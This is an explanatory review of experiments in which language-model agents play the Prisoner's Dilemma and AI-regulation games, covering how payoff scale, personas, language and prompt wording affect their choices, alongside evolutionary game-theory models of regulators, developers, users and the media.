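The agents knew that every game lasted ten rounds, and they could not send messages. If the program could not interpret a reply after three attempts, it recorded a defection, so unclear replies could only lower the cooperation rate. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated. A scale of 1 means the original penalties.

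| Scale | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 38 | 37 | 43 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 44 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 54 | 64 | 60 | 58 | 64 | 68 | 63 | 66 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 69 | 87 | 80 | 77 | 71 | 70 | 75 | 73 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 49 | 46 | 43 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 44 | 82 | 63 | 81 | 91 | 86 | 88 | 65 | 87 |

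Grok's rate varied by 64 percentage points, GPT's by 24 and Gemini's by 19, compared with about 10 for Qwen and 8 for Claude. Ten averages will differ somewhat by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and measured the range each time. For all five models, the shuffled labels almost never produced a range as large as the real one.

GPT and Grok cooperated more at large payoff scales than at the smallest, while Qwen cooperated somewhat less. The average across all five models varies by only 15 points, which hides much of this difference. A fixed dislike of betrayal can't explain why GPT and Grok cooperated more, because it should matter less as the penalties grow, making them defect more.

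Grok's results also suggest that something besides the size of the stakes affects cooperation. Its cooperation drops at 0.5 and again at 100, then recovers, and both dips appear in all five languages. A player responding only to the stakes would probably change its behavior more smoothly. The particular numbers in the prompts may also matter, perhaps because of how the model splits them into the units of text it processes. Han and colleagues tested one version of this idea on Gemini by writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two. That changed cooperation by only about 1 point, compared with nearly 10 points when the scale changed from 0.1 to 1, so trailing zeros do not explain the effect of scale on Gemini.

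The effect was already present in the first round, when the agents had seen only the prompt. Grok's cooperation in that round varied by 76 points across the scales and Gemini's by 37. In later rounds, an agent's move depended more on its own previous choice than on its partner's. Grok, for example, was 69 points more likely to cooperate if it had just cooperated, but only 19 points more likely if its partner had. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated. This fits poorly with describing the agents as Tit-for-Tat players, who respond only to their partner. About 95% of the games labelled Tit-for-Tat in this study didn't exactly fit any of the four strategies.

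Human players respond to stakes too, but the effects are usually modest and appear when the sums are large relative to income. Much of the change in the models' play happened at a payoff scale of 1 or below, where the differences would be trivial to a person.

### Selfish agents that cooperate

The next table shows how many percentage points more often agents given a cooperative persona cooperated than agents given a selfish one. A negative number means the selfish agents cooperated more.

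| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty in the prompt is above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more as cooperative agents, the persona made almost no difference to GPT, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more as selfish agents. In the February 2025 experiments, by contrast, selfish agents had reliably defected. Han and colleagues also tested a preview model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose cooperative agents cooperated far more than its selfish ones at every scale. They put its results in an appendix because Google might change or withdraw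 the model.

Han and colleagues think the interrogation story may explain the results for Qwen and Grok, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who cooperates with the police by betraying the other suspect.

Another possibility is that some models treat small penalties as rewards. These are the original numbers for one agent:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 6 | 0 |
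| Agent chooses B | 10 | 2 |

If the numbers are penalties, A is better in both columns, so choosing A is defection. If an agent misreads them as rewards, B is better in both columns, yet both players would do better if they both chose A (6 each) than if they both chose B (2 each). The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but A and B have swapped roles. A selfish agent that misreads the numbers would choose B, which FAIRGAME records as cooperation, and a cooperative one would choose A, which FAIRGAME records as defection.

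That would produce the reversal in the table. Huynh and colleagues had already suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties in Vietnamese at a scale of 0.1. They made a similar mistake when they listed 10 as the most tempting payoff in a game where 10 is the worst penalty. Nobody has tested this explanation on the 2026 models, but researchers could do so by asking each agent, before it chooses, which outcome is best for it.

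### A fault in the Arabic and Chinese prompts

In two of the five languages, the prompt could lead to this misreading. Han and colleagues report that FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese files for the Prisoner's Dilemma describe the four outcomes as penalties but then tell the agent to maximise its reward. The files for the other three languages don't have this fault. Han and colleagues kept the faulty wording so that their experiment would match the published version of the game.

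An agent with the faulty prompt can follow the description and keep the numbers low, or follow the goal and make them high, and the same choice is cooperation or betrayal depending on which it follows. Researchers can't correct the old results by swapping the labels, because they don't know which part of the prompt each model followed, and this may have varied between runs.

The fault therefore undermines any claim that models are more or less cooperative in Arabic or Chinese than in another language. If Buscemi and colleagues used the same files in February 2025, as seems likely, it affects 28,800 of their 72,000 Prisoner's Dilemma decisions. The high penalties they found in Chinese and the widely varying ones in Arabic could come from the prompt. The fault could also account for part of each model's score for inconsistency between languages, which combines all five. Native speakers had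 edited the translations, but this evidently didn't prevent the fault.

Huynh and colleagues' claim that Arabic prompts produce the most defection has the same weakness, and it also contradicts their own appendix. The communication study also used Arabic. Messages did change Llama's play there, but if the Arabic prompt had the same fault, lower penalties may not mean that the agents were trying to cooperate.

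Comparisons within a language are more reliable. The faulty sentence is the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain why cooperation changes with the size of the penalties, though it might make a model more sensitive to them. It also can't fully explain the persona reversal in Qwen, Gemini and Grok. Arabic and Chinese are two of the five languages, so if the other three showed no effect, they could lower the average persona effect by at most 40 points. At small scales, the reversal was larger than that for Qwen and slightly larger for Gemini and Grok. For Claude and GPT, the reversal could come entirely from Arabic and Chinese, and the paper doesn't break this result down by language.

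The reported fault doesn't affect comparisons between English, French and Vietnamese. The February 2025 finding that penalties were lower in English than in Vietnamese is therefore unaffected, as are the public goods results, which used only those two languages. The fault also doesn't affect the finding that agents coordinated best in French in the Battle of the Sexes, because that game does have rewards to maximise.

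The 2026 data allow the same comparison for newer models. These are the percentages of cooperative decisions at the original penalties, with 40 games behind each figure:

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 37 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86 | 55 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 | 78 | 81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 37 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 88 | 80 | 99 |

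With so few games, gaps of a few points could easily be chance, but GPT's 36-point gap between English and Vietnamese is far too large for that, so the prompt's language clearly can change how a model plays. GPT and Claude cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese, but Grok cooperated more in Vietnamese, so the 2025 pattern of more cooperation in English does not hold for every model.

An early version of *More at Stake*, from January 2026, claimed that language sometimes matters as much as the choice of model, or more. The accepted version is more cautious. In its breakdown of the differences between average cooperation rates, the model accounts for 45% of the variation and language on its own for 1.5%. Another 17% comes from models reacting differently to particular languages, but that figure includes the faulty prompts. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five translations as five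 different prompts, and don't attribute the differences to language or culture. Even the three sound translations may differ in ways that nobody has noticed, as the texts in Buscemi's 2024 sentiment study did.

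## What do the regulation games predict, and do language models trust regulators?

In the games so far, every player had the same choices and payoffs. With The Anh Han's group at Teesside, Buscemi also used FAIRGAME for games with unequal roles, such as a user, a developer and a regulator of AI. Han's group had already worked out mathematically how such players should behave, so the language models could be compared with its predictions. Payoffs in these games are rewards, so higher is better.

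### Learning by imitation

The prediction comes from evolutionary game theory, which doesn't assume that players can work out their best move. Each player belongs to a population and follows a fixed strategy. Now and then, a player compares payoffs with another member of the same population and may copy that member's strategy. If player A earns *f*<sub>A</sub> on average and player B earns *f*<sub>B</sub>, A copies B with probability

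1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)))

The number β sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0, A copies B half the time, whatever each earns. If B earns 4 more than A, the probability that A copies B is about 60% at β = 0.1, the value used in the first regulation papers, and 98% at β = 1. Better strategies therefore tend to spread, but a worse one sometimes spreads by luck.

Players also occasionally switch strategy at random, because otherwise a population in which everyone used the same strategy would never change. The researchers calculate the share of time the populations spend in each combination of strategies. For very large populations, they use a simpler equation without randomness, in which a strategy's share *x* grows at a rate of *x*(1 − *x*) times its payoff advantage.

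### Why would a regulator enforce the rules?

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) set out the original game in *Trust AI Regulation?*, before Buscemi joined the work. Users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to be strict or lenient. The regulators act in their own interest, as a private auditing firm might.

In their main example, a safe system is worth 4 to the user who adopts it. Adoption also brings the developer 4 in sales and the regulator 4 in funding. Safety costs the developer 0.5. Strict regulation costs 0.5 when it is cheap and 5 when it is expensive. A strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5, and imposing the fine costs the regulator another 0.5. With cheap regulation and a user who always trusts, the payoffs are:

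| Developer | Regulator | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Strict | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lenient | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Strict | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lenient | 4 | 4 |

A regulator facing a safe developer gets a payoff of 4 by being lenient and 3.5 by being strict, so leniency spreads. Once regulators are lenient, a developer gets 4 by cutting corners and 3.5 by being safe, so unsafe development spreads too. A bigger fine would not help, because the developer pays it and the regulator still saves money by not checking.

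Users then adopt unsafe AI anyway if it is still somewhat useful, but stop adopting AI altogether if it harms them.

The first of two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues tried is a government bonus to regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. If the bonus exceeds the cost of imposing the fine by 1.5 and all users trust, regulators do better by being strict only while more than a third of developers are unsafe (0.5/1.5). Developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators are strict (also 0.5/1.5). When strict regulators make most developers safe, they have few left to catch, so they relax and unsafe developers return.

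The second remedy is conditional trust, in which users can see a regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator then loses its funding. When the developer is safe, a lenient regulator gets 0 and a strict one gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Under a strict regulator, the developer gets 3.5 for a safe system and 2.5 for an unsafe one, so it makes the system safe. In the calculations for cheap regulation, conditional trust led users to trust, regulators to be strict and developers to build safe systems, whether unsafe AI was harmful or merely less useful.

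Conditional trust fails when regulation is expensive. A strict regulator then gets a payoff of 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by being lenient and losing its users. Conditional trust can even reduce adoption, because users reject systems that would have been somewhat useful.

The remedy also relies on the generous assumption that users learn the regulator's true reputation for free. A strict regulator in this game fines unsafe developers but doesn't keep their product off the market, so a careful user can still end up with it.

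### GPT-4o and Mistral Large as users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (April 2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave the three roles to LLM agents. In each game, all three agents ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. They couldn't exchange messages, and in the main experiments they had no personas. The team varied the cost of regulation, the regulator's bonus and the value of unsafe AI to the user (0.8 or −0.4).

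This game is a better test than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it isn't in the textbooks. However, the models' choices are only loosely comparable to the theory's predictions, because the theory describes where populations end up after imitating one another for a long time, while a model in a one-shot game chooses once without imitating anyone.

Without conditional trust, the GPT-4o agents playing users mostly refused to adopt AI. Those playing regulators were often strict, and more often when the bonus was larger, while those playing developers were divided. Mistral's agents behaved similarly when the cost of regulation was low. When it was high, Mistral's users tended to trust, its developers to choose safety, and its regulators to be strict.

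Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and compliant, while Mistral's users refused AI, its developers were unsafe and its regulators were lenient. In theory, the cost of regulation should determine which outcome occurs. But GPT-4o's agents leaned towards trust at both costs, though they defected somewhat more at the higher one, and Mistral's agents leaned against trust at both. Each model therefore matched the theory at only one of the two costs.

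The results changed again when the agents played ten rounds. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users' trust stayed low throughout. In Mistral's games, trust and cooperation dipped in the early rounds and then recovered. The effect of conditional trust over ten rounds is less clear. In their results section, Buscemi and colleagues describe Mistral's agents as still mostly trusting and compliant, but in the discussion they conclude that users would not trust under this condition.

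The team then gave one agent at a time a persona, such as a risk-averse user, an aggressive developer or a strict regulator. They tested personas only in one-shot games where trust was conditional, regulation cost little and unsafe AI was harmful. In most of these games, with both models, users refused to trust, developers built unsafe AI and regulators were lenient. Without personas, users played by GPT-4o had trusted.

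That is odd, because the agents moved without seeing each other's choices, and in the main experiments they didn't know each other's personas. If both were still true, a developer's persona could not have influenced the user, and the user's prompt should have been the same as before. Either the new prompts revealed the personas to everyone, or something else about those prompts changed the models' choices.

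### Does the distrust come from training data?

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models based their choices on both the payoffs and what they had learned about the real world. Regulators are trying out new laws such as the EU AI Act, some developers are more careful than others, and surveys show that people trust AI only partly. The models' distrust might reflect the poor reputation of regulators in their training text. The team offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

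The users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt AI, and something other than the payoffs certainly influenced them. When unsafe AI was worth 0.8, a user without conditional trust got at least 0.8 by adopting and 0 by refusing, so adopting was always the better choice. In the version where unsafe AI was harmful, adopting an unsafe system lost the user only 0.4, a tenth of the gain from a safe one, so adopting had a positive average payoff if more than one developer in eleven was safe.

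But the training data is a weak explanation for the rest of the results. A model's training doesn't change between a one-shot game and a ten-round one, yet Mistral went from refusing AI to trusting it. Buscemi and colleagues also see the influence of training data in GPT-4o's greater trust under conditional trust, so they use the same explanation for trust and distrust. A direct test would keep the payoffs and change the story, for instance to aircraft makers and an aviation authority. If the models also refused to fly, views about AI regulation in their training data would not be the reason.

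### Adding the media

Users can trust conditionally only if someone tells them what regulators are doing. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), which Buscemi co-authored, adds a fourth player to do this. This player is the commentariat, the media and other opinion leaders who advise users whether to adopt an AI system. A commentator can investigate, which lowers its payoff but always produces a correct recommendation, or it can guess. Users either follow the recommendation or never adopt AI.

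Let *b* be the reputation a commentator gains from a correct recommendation, *w* the reputation lost through a wrong one, *c* the cost of investigating and *p* the chance that a guess is wrong. If users follow the advice, an investigator gets *b* − *c* and a guesser gets (1 − *p*)*b* − *pw* on average. Investigating is better when

*c* < *p*(*b* + *w*)

Balabanova and colleagues define *p* once as the chance of a wrong guess and once as the chance of a correct one, but the payoffs fit the first definition. With *p* = 0.5 and *w* = 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any *b* above 0. One that costs 5 is worthwhile only when *b* is above 9, which is more than twice what a safe AI system is worth to its user.

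The commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, users adopt only safe systems. A safe developer then receives a payoff of 3.5 and an unsafe one receives nothing, whatever the regulator does. The regulator saves money by being lenient, and no player gains by changing strategy. Safe development is therefore stable without active regulators, as long as commentators benefit from investigating and safety costs less than the developer earns from sales.

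If journalists investigate regulators, the result is conditional trust, with the regulators' reputations coming from the journalists. This outcome requires more conditions: investigating must still be worthwhile, strict regulation must cost less than the funding it secures, and the fine must be larger than the cost of safety.

On these numbers, it is better for the media to investigate developers than regulators. But the comparison assumes that both kinds of investigation cost the same and never fail. Finding a hidden flaw in an AI system could be much harder than checking whether a regulator carries out inspections.

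GPT-4o and Mistral Large also played a one-round version of this game without personas. Commentators investigated when the reputational gain was large enough, and GPT-4o's commentators did so more readily than Mistral's. When commentators investigated developers, the developers were mostly safe and the regulators always lenient, as predicted. When commentators investigated regulators instead, the regulators were still mostly lenient and more developers were unsafe.

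Balabanova and colleagues count the leniency in the second case as a departure from theory, but whether it is one depends on the cost of regulation. The sample prompt in their appendix, from the game in which the media investigate developers, sets that cost at 5. If the other games used the same value, then when the media investigated and developers were safe, a strict regulator got at most −1 and a lenient one got 0, so leniency was the better choice.

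### Which action is Option A?

A more serious problem with the same prompt is that it describes each role's two actions in words, then asks the agent to choose between "Option A" and "Option B" without explaining which is which. An agent can only work this out from the payoffs in a list of 16 outcomes. In the first outcome, everyone chooses A, and the regulator gets −1, the developer 3.5, the user 4 and the commentator −5. These are the payoffs when the regulator is strict, the developer acts safely, the user adopts and the commentator investigates.

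| Role | Described first | Described second | Option A, according to the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Trust developers to regulate themselves | Require verification | Require verification |
| Developer | Develop quickly | Be cautious | Be cautious |
| User | Reject AI | Adopt AI | Adopt AI |
| Commentator | Pay for accuracy | Risk a wrong recommendation | Pay for accuracy |

For three of the four roles, Option A is not the action described first, though most readers would assume it is. A regulator that made this assumption while trying to require verification would choose B, and the program would record it as lenient. An agent that looked only at the payoffs would be unaffected. Balabanova and colleagues used the same neutral labels as the first FAIRGAME experiments, but here the models have to guess which action each label stands for.

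The three-player experiment may have the same problem. Buscemi and colleagues put its prompt in a supplement, but the personas in the main paper come in the same order and in nearly the same words: reject before adopt, fast before cautious, lenient before strict. If the prompt followed that order, Option B would mean adopting AI, developing it carefully and requiring verification. If the payoffs instead made trust, safety and strictness Option A, three agents that chose B would be scored as refusing, unsafe and lenient. Mistral's apparent collapse of trust could then be a choice to trust that was scored as a refusal.

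Researchers could easily settle this by stating what each option means and rerunning the games with the labels swapped. Until someone does, the experiments don't show whether either model trusts regulators.

### What if users stop checking?

The mathematical results depend on which strategies the players can use, not on the prompt. In the media game, users can follow the commentators or avoid AI, but they can't adopt it blindly.

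*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction. Buscemi is one of its 18 authors. The model has no regulator and no language models. Users choose between always adopting AI, never adopting it, following free media that guess, and paying for good media that judge a developer correctly 90% of the time. As an example of media pressure, the paper cites a 2024 investigation by the news site Vox, after which OpenAI removed contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising the company.

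In the main example, adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer and a safe system is worth 0.4 to the user. Safety costs the developer 0.1, and good media cost the user 0.1. If all users follow good media, a safe developer sells to 90% of them and gets 0.26 on average, while an unsafe one sells to 10% and gets 0.04, so developers become safe. Once they are, a user who pays for good media also gets 0.26 on average, but one who adopts without advice gets 0.4. Users therefore stop paying, unsafe developers spread by exploiting them, and good media become worth paying for again.

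The result is a cycle rather than lasting safety, and some populations never enter it. Of about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing AI. Smaller simulated populations left that state because players occasionally switched strategies at random. Cooperation also collapsed when good media or safety cost too much, or when the media were wrong too often.

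Han's group has since studied blind trust again, without Buscemi. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier models confused trusting an AI system with adopting it. They define trust as checking less often, in a game where the same user and developer meet repeatedly and each check has a cost. For example, a user might check every time at first, then only occasionally after several good experiences. Safe AI became widespread when penalties exceeded the extra cost of safety and checking cost little enough for users to keep doing it now and then. Otherwise, developers ended up producing unsafe AI, which either everyone or nobody used.

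### Advice for policymakers

Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to evaluate AI, subsidise organisations that do it well, and help users find out which regulators are reliable. They suggest, for example, that evaluators register their tests in advance. Balabanova and colleagues add that, besides making AI systems transparent, developers and regulators should be transparent as institutions, because this lowers the cost of investigating them.

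This advice follows from the equations, so it is only as reliable as the payoffs in them. Nobody measured the payoff of 4 that a regulator is assumed to earn from adoption, and a public authority whose budget doesn't depend on how many people use AI would have no such reason to care about its reputation. The researchers acknowledge other simplifications: developers don't race each other, users can't choose between products, and companies can't move to a country with looser rules. The media follow-up also leaves out bias and any harm to people other than the user.

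Buscemi and colleagues also take the LLM experiments as a warning against automating governance, especially the governance of AI. The experiments support this warning better than they support any claim about trust. Changing the model, the number of rounds or one agent's persona was enough to turn adoption into refusal. If the order of the options also affected the results, the warning is stronger, since an official who asked a model for advice on regulation could make the same mistake in the prompt and never notice.
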